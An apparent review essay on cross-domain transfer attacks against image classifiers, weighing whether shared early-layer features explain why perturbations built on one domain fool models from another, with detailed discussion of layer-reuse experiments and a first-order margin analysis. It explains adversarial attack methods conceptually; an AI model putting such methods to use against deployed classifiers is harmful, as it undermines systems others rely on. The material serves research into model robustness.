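# Cross-domain transfer of adversarial attacks and the role of early-layer features in convolutional networks

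## What it means to attack a model through one trained on something else

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. An attacker who knows the classifier's internal weights can compute this change directly. One who doesn't can compute it on another model, the surrogate, and apply it to the target, the victim. Researchers call this a transfer attack. A domain is a kind of image together with the set of labels a model learns for it, such as everyday photographs in a thousand categories or chest X-rays marked for pneumonia. A transfer attack is cross-domain when the surrogate and victim belong to different domains.

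Such attacks work, but better against some models than others. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built an attack using only ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and a classifier trained on it. The attack cut the accuracy of a bird-species classifier from 87.35% to 32.74%, but that of a house-number digit classifier only from 96.03% to 90.44%.

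### What the layers compute and how an attack disturbs them

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. An ImageNet classifier typically takes 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. A convolutional network processes these values in layers. The first layer slides many small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then applies a simple function to the sums, usually one that sets negative sums to zero. This produces one map per filter showing where its pattern occurs, and these maps are the layer's features. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, so each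 later value depends on a larger part of the image. The final layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly measuring its error on labelled images and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) examined what individual filters respond to after training by finding the input that activates each one most strongly. Filters in the early layers, nearest the input, responded most strongly to colours and edges. Those in the middle layers responded to textures, and those in the late layers, nearest the output, tended to respond to whole objects.

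The attacker uses the same method as training, but computes how the error changes with each pixel instead of each weight. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network that had correctly recognised a panda labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence. Each pixel barely changes, but the effects add up because the image has 150,528 values and every change is chosen to raise the error.

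Taking several small steps instead of one fits the perturbation more closely to the model used to compute it, which does not always help against a different model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared a one-step and a ten-step attack on ResNet-50 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. The one-step attack caused errors on 49.2% of images and the ten-step attack on 99.6%. When they passed the same perturbed images to VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the one-step attack caused errors on 54.6% and the ten-step attack on 36.5%.

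Some attackers avoid computing a new perturbation for every image. They may train a perturbation generator, a second network that alters any input image in a single pass, or search for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed such a pattern on the network VGG-19. It changed the predicted label on 77.8% of images for that network and on 53.6% to 73.5% for five other architectures. All six networks were ImageNet classifiers, so this is transfer within one domain.

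### The formal problem

Let V be the victim, x an image from the victim's domain, and M the attacker's procedure for altering images. Zhang and colleagues ask for an M such that

V(M(x)) ≠ V(x), with |M(x)ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

and they require the attacker to build M from source-domain models and data alone. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Most cross-domain studies set it to 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the same figure because it is small beside the largest values in a typical image, around 250, and leaves the change almost invisible. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows 16, which makes its success rates hard to compare with results at 10.

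The restriction applies to building M. During the attack, the attacker has x, the picture to alter, but not the victim's training data, label set or weights. In the strict version, the attacker also never sees the victim's outputs. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) defines the standard setting as one where the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients and cannot query it. More queries make the attack much more effective. *NAT* (2025) reports that victims trained on other datasets averaged 40.94% accuracy when the attacker had one query and 12.38% with forty.

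The condition above describes an untargeted attack, in which any change of label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen output, which is awkward to specify when the attacker does not know what labels the victim model uses. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (2025) handles this by targeting the features of an example picture instead of a class name.

### Five ways in which attacker and victim can differ

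A surrogate "trained on something else" may differ from the victim in its training images, label set, architecture, or task. For example, the surrogate may classify pictures while the victim locates objects in them. The images used to build the attack may also differ from the victim's training images. Experiments vary these factors in different combinations.

| Experiment | Images used to build the attack | Surrogate's training images | Label set | Architecture | Task |
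|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern, one ImageNet classifier to another (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Same | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Generator trained on comics against an ImageNet classifier, ImageNet victim (Nakka and Salzmann) | Different | Same | Same | Mostly different | Same |
| Generator trained on comics against an X-ray classifier, ImageNet victim (Nakka and Salzmann) | Different | Different | Different | Mostly different | Same |
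| Generator trained on ImageNet against an ImageNet classifier, victims for birds, cars and aircraft (Zhang and colleagues) | Different | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Generator trained on comics against an ImageNet classifier, object detector as victim (Nakka and Salzmann) | Different | Different | Different | Mostly different | Different |

Nakka and Salzmann call the comics attack with an ImageNet surrogate "strict" and the one with an X-ray surrogate "extreme". Other work does not distinguish the two settings. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reported that a generator trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images could fool ImageNet classifiers with success rates of up to about 99%. The rates near 99% come from generators trained against an ImageNet classifier. The paintings were unlabelled, and no model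 had been trained to classify them. They served only as input images for the generator, and every gradient came from a network trained on the same images and labels as the victim.

This is a much weaker test than one in which the attacker never uses an ImageNet model. With paintings as the practice images and a budget of 10, a generator trained against an ImageNet ResNet-152 changed VGG-19's label on 85.88% of images, compared with 47.12% for one trained against an X-ray classifier. The two surrogates also have different architectures, so the domain may not account for the whole gap. Summaries can easily lose the distinction between the two tests. For example, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) describes cross-domain perturbations as ones computed on a task such as paintings or medical images that transfer to models trained on a distinct task.

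Researchers still use these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues separate cross-model transfer, cross-dataset transfer (different training data) and cross-domain transfer, which they say involves a shift of both task and meaning. Under cross-domain transfer they list both image generators and prompts that defeat the safety rules of language models. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses the term for attacks built on ImageNet and aimed at bird, car and aircraft classifiers, as in the fourth row of the table. The use of "cross-dataset" also varies. For Alecci and colleagues, it can mean that the surrogate was trained on cats and dogs from Google's image search and the victim on cats and dogs from Bing's. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, train all their detectors of faked faces on one dataset and take only the attacked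 pictures from another.

### Two ways of counting success

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Accuracy after attack is the share of perturbed images the victim labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two would add up to 100% if the victim labeled every clean image correctly, but real victims mislabel some clean images, so the sum need not be 100%.

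In a hypothetical set of 100 images, the victim labels 75 correctly before the attack. The perturbation makes it mislabel 30 of those 75. Of the 25 it already had wrong, 10 change to another wrong label, 2 change to the correct label by chance, and 13 keep the same wrong label.

| Measure | Images counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 30 + 10 + 2 | 42% |
| Accuracy after attack | 45 + 2 | 47% |
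| Share misclassified after attack | 30 + 10 + 13 | 53% |
| Share of initially correct images that become errors | 30 of 75 | 40% |

An attack that did nothing would have a fooling rate of 0% on these images, but the victim would still misclassify 25% of them. Wang and colleagues and *The Scissors Effect* both use the share misclassified as their "attack success rate", which therefore includes errors the attack didn't cause. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by testing only on 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in its glossary as the share of images the victim misclassifies, and a page later as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim.

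The gap is widest for weak attacks, which are common across domains. Naseer and colleagues found that random noise with a budget of 10 changed VGG-19's label on 23.59% of images and left its accuracy at 64.65%. Those figures add up to 88.24%, so at least 11.76% of the images kept a label that was already wrong. The gap nearly disappears for their strongest attacks. With full access to VGG-16, a generator trained on paintings had a fooling rate of 99.58% and reduced accuracy to 0.4%.

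### Why every result needs a noise control

In that experiment, random noise alone changed nearly a quarter of VGG-19's labels. A fooling rate therefore means little without the rate for random noise of the same size.

Theory might suggest that random noise is too weak to matter. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analysed linear classifiers, which weight and add up the pixel values. An adversarial perturbation changes each value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. To change the label, noise must therefore be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values, which is 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

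An adversarial perturbation's advantage over random noise shrinks when it isn't made for the specific image or the specific classifier under attack. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) compared one fixed pattern with a random vector on a small image collection. The pattern needed an overall size of 2,000 to change 40% of labels, while the random vector needed 10,000. A perturbation from another domain is even less specific to the victim model. When Naseer and colleagues used X-rays both to train the surrogate and to build the attack, the fooling rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 22.00%, compared with 18.06% for noise.

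The budget also matters here, because raising it from 10 to 32 increased the fooling rate of plain noise on VGG-19 from 23.59% to 61.07%. A cross-domain attack that reached 60% at the larger budget would have done no better than noise. Perturbations with the same ε can also differ in size, since a generator can push most pixels to the limit while Gaussian noise, depending on its spread, may move many of them much less. Random changes of exactly plus or minus ε would be a stricter control. Zhang and colleagues compared their results on the digit classifier with those of rival attacks but not with noise, so the classifier's loss of 5.59 points is hard to interpret.

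### Why should this work at all?

Transfer between two ImageNet classifiers is not very surprising, since both learned the same labels from the same photographs and may well depend on the same cues. An X-ray classifier and a photograph classifier share no labels or images, and the definition of a perturbation gives no obvious reason why one made for lung X-rays should affect the recognition of dogs.

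Zhang and colleagues look for the answer in the network's intermediate layers, which they write "presumably extract general features". They cite 2014 experiments by Yosinski and colleagues on which layers of a trained network can be reused for another task. If networks from different domains detect much the same edges and textures before assigning different labels, a perturbation that corrupts those features in the surrogate could also corrupt them in the victim. The victim's later layers would then receive damaged input, whatever they were trained to recognise.

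How much of the transfer shared early features explain depends partly on what counts as early. Zhang and colleagues say they disrupt "low-level features", but in VGG-16 they attack the output of the third pooling layer, which comes after seven of the network's thirteen convolutional layers. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* takes features from the same layer and calls it a mid-layer. It also depends on whether a change within ε can disturb a shared feature enough to alter the prediction, since two networks could have identical edge detectors that are both hard to disturb.

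## The 2014 experiments on which layers can be reused for another task

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) started from a pattern that practitioners already knew. Convolutional networks trained on photographs almost always learn colour blobs and Gabor filters (striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle) in their first layer. The same filters appear whether networks are trained to classify photographs or trained without labels, so they don't seem specific to one task. The last layer is specific to its task, since its scores for one set of labels are of little use for another. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know where between these layers the features stop being reusable, and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

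In the 2014 experiments, features learned on task A counted as general, with respect to task B, to the extent that a network could use them for B without losing accuracy. Features that reduced accuracy on B counted as specific to A. This definition depends on the pair of tasks, so the same layer can be general for two similar tasks and specific for two distant ones.

The question matters for transfer learning, in which an engineer with few labelled images copies layers from a network trained on a large collection. The engineer then trains only the remaining layers, or lets the copied layers adjust as well, which is called fine-tuning. How many layers are worth copying depends on how general they are.

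### Copying and freezing the first layers

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer network on each set and called the two networks baseA and baseB. The architecture was a close copy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every value depends on all the values in the previous layer.

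They then copied the first n layers of baseA into a new network, for n from 1 to 7. They froze these layers so that later training could not change them, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those on B. The result is the transfer network AnB. In A3B, for example, layers 1 to 3 come from baseA and layers 4 to 8 are trained on B. If A3B classifies B's images as well as baseB does, A's third-layer features are general for B.

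A low score for A3B would be ambiguous, because freezing layers may lower the score whatever features they contain. The control network BnB tests for this by copying and freezing the first n layers of baseB and training the rest on B again, so the task never changes. Yosinski and colleagues also trained a version of each network, marked with a plus sign, in which the copied layers kept learning.

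| Network | Source of the first n layers | What learns during training on B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseB | Random weights | All layers | Reference accuracy |
| BnB | baseB | Only the layers above n | The cost of splitting a network |
| AnB | baseA | Only the layers above n | The cost of splitting plus the cost of A's features |
| BnB+ | baseB | All layers | The effect of longer training |
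| AnB+ | baseA | All layers | The effect of having first learned A |

Each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor. Yosinski and colleagues had time for four random splits and only a few runs for each n, so small differences between neighbouring layers are uncertain.

A random split also makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has 13 classes in the cat family, from tabby to cheetah, and each half contains six or seven of them on average. Both base networks therefore learn features for recognising cats.

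### Results for two random halves of ImageNet

The network baseB labelled 62.5% of the test images correctly. The same architecture reached 57.5% on all 1,000 classes, a harder task because there are twice as many classes to choose from.

The new network did almost as well as baseB when A's first one or two layers were frozen in place. Freezing three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing four to seven reduced it more, with a drop of about 8 percentage points at layer 7.

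The BnB networks also lost accuracy, so these figures alone are not enough to show that features become steadily more specific from layer 3 onwards. The BnB networks lost no accuracy at layers 1 and 2 but did at layers 3 to 6. The loss was worst at layers 4 and 5 and had almost disappeared by layers 6 and 7. Specificity cannot be the cause of this loss, because the copied layers came from a network trained on the same images.

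Yosinski and colleagues attributed this loss to co-adaptation. In ordinary training, neighbouring layers adjust to each other at every step and come to depend on each other's details. When one layer is frozen and the next restarts from random weights, only the new layer can adjust. The original upper layers of baseB show that a matching solution exists, but training often fails to reach it. Near the output, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which training does easily.

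The control splits the total loss into two parts:

acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)].

The first bracket is the loss from broken co-adaptation and the second is the loss from specificity. Suppose baseB scores 62%, B4B 58% and A4B 57%. A4B then scores 5 points below baseB, with 4 points lost from splitting the network and 1 from using A's features. The subtraction assumes that splitting baseA does as much damage as splitting baseB, which is reasonable when A and B are random halves of one collection.

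Co-adaptation accounted for most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5, and specificity for most of it at layers 6 and 7, which are fully connected in AlexNet. For these two tasks, then, specificity became the larger problem only after the convolutional layers, and the middle layers were more general than the raw AnB scores suggest.

When the copied layers could keep learning, the drops in accuracy disappeared. BnB+ matched baseB, and AnB+ beat baseB by 1.6 points on average over all values of n and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. BnB+ trained for just as long as AnB+, which still beat it by 1.4 points on average, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised that earlier training on the other half of ImageNet still helped after 450,000 further training steps on a large dataset.

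### A more distant task, and random filters

To make the tasks less alike, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made objects and 449 classes of natural ones. They sorted most classes using WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. They sorted the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made, for example, and strawberry as natural.

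The accuracy loss grew faster with this split than with the random split as more layers were frozen, reaching about 25 points at layer 7 compared with 8. The paper reports no BnB control for this split, so the loss can't be divided between co-adaptation and specificity as before. Specificity probably caused most of the loss at layer 7, because co-adaptation did little damage at that layer in the random split. The proportions in the middle layers are unknown.

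The 2014 experiments also tested networks whose first n layers were frozen at random, untrained weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Even features from a distant task worked much better than random weights. Jarrett and colleagues (2009) had found random filters almost as good as learned ones, but in networks of two or three layers and on a much smaller image collection.

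The near-chance scores may reflect failed training rather than a lack of useful features in the frozen layers. Yosinski and colleagues note that training failed to converge in the network with three random layers, and that other settings might do much better. The same architecture also stayed at chance level when they trained every layer on between 5 and 100 images per class.

### What the accuracy figures measure

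Yosinski and colleagues measured only each network's accuracy on ordinary photographs after its upper layers had trained on labelled images from task B. They tested no adversarial inputs, so their results do not show how a shared feature behaves when someone deliberately disturbs it. Both tasks came from ImageNet, and all the networks had the same architecture. Even the man-made and natural image sets are much closer to each other than either is to chest X-rays.

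The experiments also test whether B *can use* A's features, which is different from whether a network trained on B would learn the same features itself. In AnB, the upper layers adapt to A's features by training on several hundred thousand images. The victim network in a transfer attack has its own early layers, trained on its own data, and its upper layers are never trained on another network's features.

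Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, argued that layers that can be reused across tasks should also be similar across networks. If one set of features serves many tasks well, networks trained on any of those tasks should tend to learn it. They trained small networks with four fully connected hidden layers to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box, and moved the charge to create related tasks. They measured how similar the layers of different networks were using correlations between their activations. The first hidden layer was similar wherever the charge was, and deeper layers generally differed more. They repeated part of the study with the 2014 method of copying and freezing layers and found the same trends. Reusable layers were therefore also similar in this simple setting,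 but the evidence for image networks is more mixed.

### How much of the fine-tuning gain comes from features

Later work has qualified the gain from fine-tuning more than any other 2014 result. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, starting from either random or ImageNet weights. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. With the full training set of about 250,000 images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's score from 96.4% to 96.7%. Four much smaller networks gained 0.1 points or nothing. On chest X-rays, some diseases were slightly easier to detect after pretraining and others slightly harder.

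Pretraining helped more when there was less data. With 5,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% from ImageNet weights. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) examined several medical image datasets and concluded that pretraining helps in most cases and that feature reuse is important. The amount of training data probably explains some of the disagreement, since the gap Raghu and colleagues measured shrank to 0.1 points with 100,000 images.

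A gain from pretrained weights can come from their scale rather than from reused features. Raghu and colleagues gave each layer of ResNet-50 new random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights, which kept the scale but destroyed every learned filter. Trained on 10,000 retinal images, the network scored 93.3% starting from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled ones and 94.8% from the real ImageNet weights. The rescaled weights therefore gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained with the ImageNet weights.

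Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, separated the two effects by cutting the new task's images into square blocks and shuffling them. Shuffling small blocks destroys edges and shapes but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. For photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it comes from reused features. For rough line drawings, the advantage showed no such decline. ImageNet weights still sped up training at every block size, even when the blocks were single pixels.

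In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a small convolutional network on images of pure random noise, then measured how fast it could memorise arbitrary labels for real photographs. Training on noise sped up the memorising, and for a while an hour spent on noise saved more than an hour of training on the photographs. Part of the speedup came from the last layer, whose weights had grown more than tenfold. The convolutional layers also contributed, and their benefit remained after Yu and Guth reset the size of those layers' weights. The experiment measured training speed in one small network, whereas the 2014 gain was in accuracy on new images. Still, it shows that a head start from pretraining is poor evidence that two tasks share features.

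These findings are less relevant to the frozen networks. In A2B, all information about an image reaches the upper layers through A's first two layers, which stay unchanged, so those two layers must preserve what is needed for B.

### Later layers in newer networks

The drop at AlexNet's later layers depends partly on its architecture, which is long out of date. In 2025, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues repeated the split between man-made and natural objects with newer networks in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*. They copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 trained on man-made objects, froze them, and trained only the final layer on natural ones. The network kept 92.5% of the accuracy it reached when all its layers were trained on natural objects. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, not far above the 2014 network. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialisation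 were inherent in deep layers, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it, but they found the opposite.

They also ran the experiment in reverse on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the output end and retraining the early ones. By the 2014 paper's reasoning, the resulting curve would imply that the late layers are general and the early ones specific. A loss that grows with the number of frozen layers is therefore not enough to show specificity. The BnB control addresses this problem by freezing the same number of layers without changing the task. In the random-halves experiment, the loss at layers 6 and 7 still indicates specificity when compared with this control. Neither the ResNet comparison nor the original comparison of man-made and natural classes has such a control.

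Babaiee and colleagues got their most striking result with ConvNeXt, a newer design that splits a convolutional layer's work into two steps. An ordinary filter detects a spatial pattern and combines all the previous layer's maps in one operation. ConvNeXt first applies a separate depthwise filter to each map to detect a spatial pattern, then uses a pointwise layer to mix the maps at each position. When Babaiee and colleagues copied and froze only the depthwise filters, accuracy on the natural classes was 86.9%, the same as without copying. It was still 86.9% when they took filters from only the first three layers and repeated them through the whole network.

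In a follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the 49,632 depthwise filters in a large ConvNeXt V2 with a scaled and shifted copy of one of eight patterns. Without retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, compared with 0.09% when they used eight random patterns. The original eight resemble blurred spots and edges, so the simple patterns once associated with the first layer occur at every depth of these networks.

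This leaves open whether the mixing of maps, where most of the learning happens, is also general. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, cite work by Cazenavette and colleagues in which networks performed about as well with their spatial filters frozen at random values, provided the mixing could still be trained. That result makes ConvNeXt's success with borrowed depthwise filters less surprising. It also limits what can be concluded from the 2014 finding on random filters, because freezing a whole AlexNet layer at random values fixes the mixing along with the spatial patterns.

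Guth and Ménard compared the mixing weights directly. They trained VGG-type networks on different sets of photographs, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and aligned the networks so that corresponding weights could be matched. The main directions in the mixing weights were similar across datasets over a range of layers, and the similarity gradually faded towards the output. The mixing weights therefore still shift gradually from general to specific, though the shift starts later than one might infer from the accuracy losses.

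Co-adaptation also appears in newer networks. Babaiee and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt on each of six image collections, then froze its pointwise layers and retrained the rest on the same collection, keeping the task unchanged as in the BnB networks. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6% on food photographs, and it also fell on four of the other five collections.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another and trained only a simple linear layer between them. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the join raised the error by at most about 3 points at any depth, even though the two halves had never trained together. The difficulty in the 2014 experiments therefore seems to come from training new upper layers from scratch over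 frozen lower ones, and much less from any unique match between two particular halves.

### Early layers outside ImageNet

The explanation of cross-domain attacks depends most on the 2014 finding that the first two layers are general, which has held up well for photographs. According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that some early layers of a network trained on pictures of places were compatible with AlexNet. Bansal and colleagues later trained one network only to tell animals from objects and joined its lower layers to a network that sorted the same pictures into ten classes. The first half of its layers worked about as well as the second network's own. When the labels were entirely random, the layers no longer matched.

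Neyshabur and colleagues also concluded that lower layers are more general, in networks fine-tuned on X-rays. They moved one layer's weights back towards their starting values, added noise and checked whether performance dropped. Layers nearer the output tolerated less disturbance. This evidence is indirect because it measures how much a trained network depends on a layer's exact weights, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the layer can be reused for another task.

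For medical images, the reusable layers are the lowest ones. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer before and after training on retinal photographs. Only the lowest two layers, or the lowest two blocks of layers in ResNet-50, stayed clearly closer to their starting state when training began from ImageNet weights than when it began from random ones. Transferring the first layer gave the largest single boost to training speed, but Gabor filters generated from a formula worked equally well without ImageNet.

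The filters turned out to be less universal than the 2014 study suggested for photographs. One of the small networks that Raghu and colleagues trained on retinal images from random weights learned no visible Gabor filters. When it started from ImageNet weights, training erased some of the Gabor filters. ResNet-50 kept its ImageNet filters, but when it started from random weights, it kept much of those too. Raghu and colleagues conclude that the network is so large for this task that its lowest layers barely need to change, which may be why filters survive fine-tuning in large networks.

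Neyshabur and colleagues compared the early layers of separately trained networks using an index of how similarly the layers respond to the same inputs. A value of 1 means identical responses up to rotation and scale. Two ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays from the same ImageNet weights scored 0.67 at the first layer. Two trained on the X-rays from random weights scored 0.0016, and a pair with one of each kind scored 0.0036. By this measure, networks that share no starting weights have almost nothing in common in their early layers, even when trained on the same images.

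That conflicts with the results from joining networks, and both methods have known weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues point out that the similarity index counts every feature, including ones the network doesn't use, so adding a thousand useless random features to a layer would lower its score without changing what it can do. Joining networks, on the other hand, can overstate how similar two layers are. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that joined small ResNets can reach high accuracy even when a late layer of one network is connected to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the linear layer produces some other input that works for the upper half, without reproducing the features that half originally received.

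The choice of images may matter as much as the method. Most of the successful joins used photographs, while the near-zero scores come from X-rays and from a network whose first layer stays close to its random initialization when trained on medical images. So an X-ray classifier trained from scratch may have quite different early filters from an ImageNet surrogate, even if the surrogate's filters would have worked well for it.

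## The argument from shared features to shared failures

Zhang and colleagues give their explanation in a single sentence, but four separate claims have to be true before a shared feature leads to a shared failure:

1. Networks trained on different images learn similar early features.
2. A perturbation that shifts those features in the surrogate also shifts them in the victim.
3. The shift survives, or grows, on its way through the victim's later layers.
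4. The shift that reaches the output is large enough to change the victim's label.

The 2014 experiments bear only on the first claim, and only indirectly.

### Two heads on one set of features

In the simplest case, the surrogate and the victim have identical early layers, so the first two claims hold by assumption. Let φ(x) be the list of features these layers compute for an image x. Each network has its own later layers, called its head, which turn φ(x) into scores for that network's labels.

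A small perturbation δ changes the features by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value, in which each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that pixel. The victim's margin m(x) is the score of its current label minus the score of the closest rival. Let aᵢ be the rate at which the margin changes as feature i rises. Then, to first order,

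m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + a · Jδ = m(x) + a₁Δφ₁ + a₂Δφ₂ + …,

where Δφᵢ is the shift in feature i. The victim changes its label when a · Jδ falls below −m(x).

The attacker knows J but neither a nor m(x). If b holds the surrogate's rates, the fast gradient sign method gives δ = −ε sign(Jᵀb). The victim's margin then changes by −ε (Jᵀa) · sign(Jᵀb). If the two heads use the features the same way, every pixel's contribution lowers the victim's margin. If the heads use the features differently, some contributions cancel, and the total can be positive, which makes the victim more confident in its original label.

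Many cross-domain attacks instead use a feature-level loss, which maximizes the shift Jδ and ignores the surrogate's labels. To first order, δ and −δ then shift the surrogate's features equally far, although one lowers the victim's margin and the other raises it. A victim with many labels is easier to fool by chance, because it fails if its margin against any rival label drops below zero.

*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) extends this kind of approximation to networks of any depth by replacing each layer with a linear function, which makes J a product of one Jacobian per layer. The approximation fails for perturbations that J maps to zero, because higher-order terms determine their effect.

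### A worked example

Suppose a surrogate filter with weights of +1 or −1 is applied to a patch of 100 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The attacker raises each value under a +1 by 0.05 and lowers each value under a −1 by 0.05. Every change adds 0.05 to the filter's sum, so the feature rises by 100 × 0.05 = 5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the feature by about √100 × 0.05 = 0.5.

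Suppose a filter in the victim correlates at 0.6 with the surrogate's. If all weights are +1 or −1, 80 of the 100 weights match the surrogate's and 20 have the opposite sign. The matching weights raise the victim's feature by 4 and the others lower it by 1, for a net rise of 3.

Whether that matters depends on the victim's head. Suppose its margin was 2 before the attack.

| Effect of the feature on the victim's margin, per unit | Change in margin | Margin after attack | Result |
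|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −1 | Label changes |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Label stays |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Label stays |
| +1 | +3 | 5 | Label stays, with more confidence |

The victim fails only if its weight on the feature is below −2/3. At the usual budget of 10/255, or about 0.039 on this scale, its feature would rise by only 2.4, so the weight would have to be below −0.85.

The example also leaves out the step that sets negative sums to zero. If the victim's sum was −4 before the attack, the perturbation raises it to −1. Both values become zero, so the victim's later layers receive the same input as before.

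### Features a network can use and features it learns

The first claim is about features that a network learns by itself, except when the victim is fine-tuned from the surrogate. Yosinski and colleagues tested only whether a network can use copied features.

Two cases show why the difference matters. In the first, the victim's features are mixtures of the surrogate's. For instance, the surrogate computes features p and q, while the victim computes p + q and p − q. A filter-by-filter comparison would show little in common. But a perturbation that raises p by 5 raises both of the victim's features by 5, and any head on the victim's features is equivalent to some head on p and q. The derivation above therefore applies unchanged.

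Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give the general version of this argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They take a network w · φ(x) and build a second one with features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel, so both networks compute the same output for every input, and any change to the pixels harms both equally. A cross-domain victim has a different head, so its output differs, but mixing the features with an invertible matrix does not by itself protect it.

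The first claim therefore requires only that the two sets of features be linear mixtures of each other. Neyshabur and colleagues found near-zero similarity between X-ray networks, but this does not rule out such a relationship, because their similarity index can fall when the mixing stretches some directions more than others.

In the second case, the two networks use different features, each sufficient for the task. Suppose colour and surface texture each distinguish ripe fruit from unripe, and the surrogate has learned colour while the victim has learned texture. If an engineer copied the surrogate's colour features into a new network and trained a head on them, the network would classify the fruit perfectly, so the 2014 test would count colour as general. But a perturbation that shifts only colour would leave the victim's texture features unchanged. This corresponds to a correlation of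 zero in the 100-pixel example, where 50 weights agree, 50 are opposite, and the victim's feature doesn't move.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes the same point with a thought experiment. If two models depend on independent subsets of the input values, an attack made specifically for one has no effect on the other. An attack made on a model that uses all the values should work on both, which is one reason a surrogate with broad features might be a good choice.

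The same paper tests whether models given identical inputs can be vulnerable to different attacks. A linear model and a quadratic model both learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The next experiment added artifacts based on XOR, a rule that depends on whether two values differ. A quadratic model can compute XOR, but a linear one can't. Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Transfer therefore depends on which of the available cues each model uses.

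For ordinary photographs, first-layer edge filters and colour blobs support the first claim more directly than the copying experiments do, because each network learns them independently. Yosinski and colleagues remark that when a network's first layer learns anything else, people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. This evidence covers only the first layer, and the retinal network, which has no visible edge filters, shows that the pattern does not extend to every kind of image.

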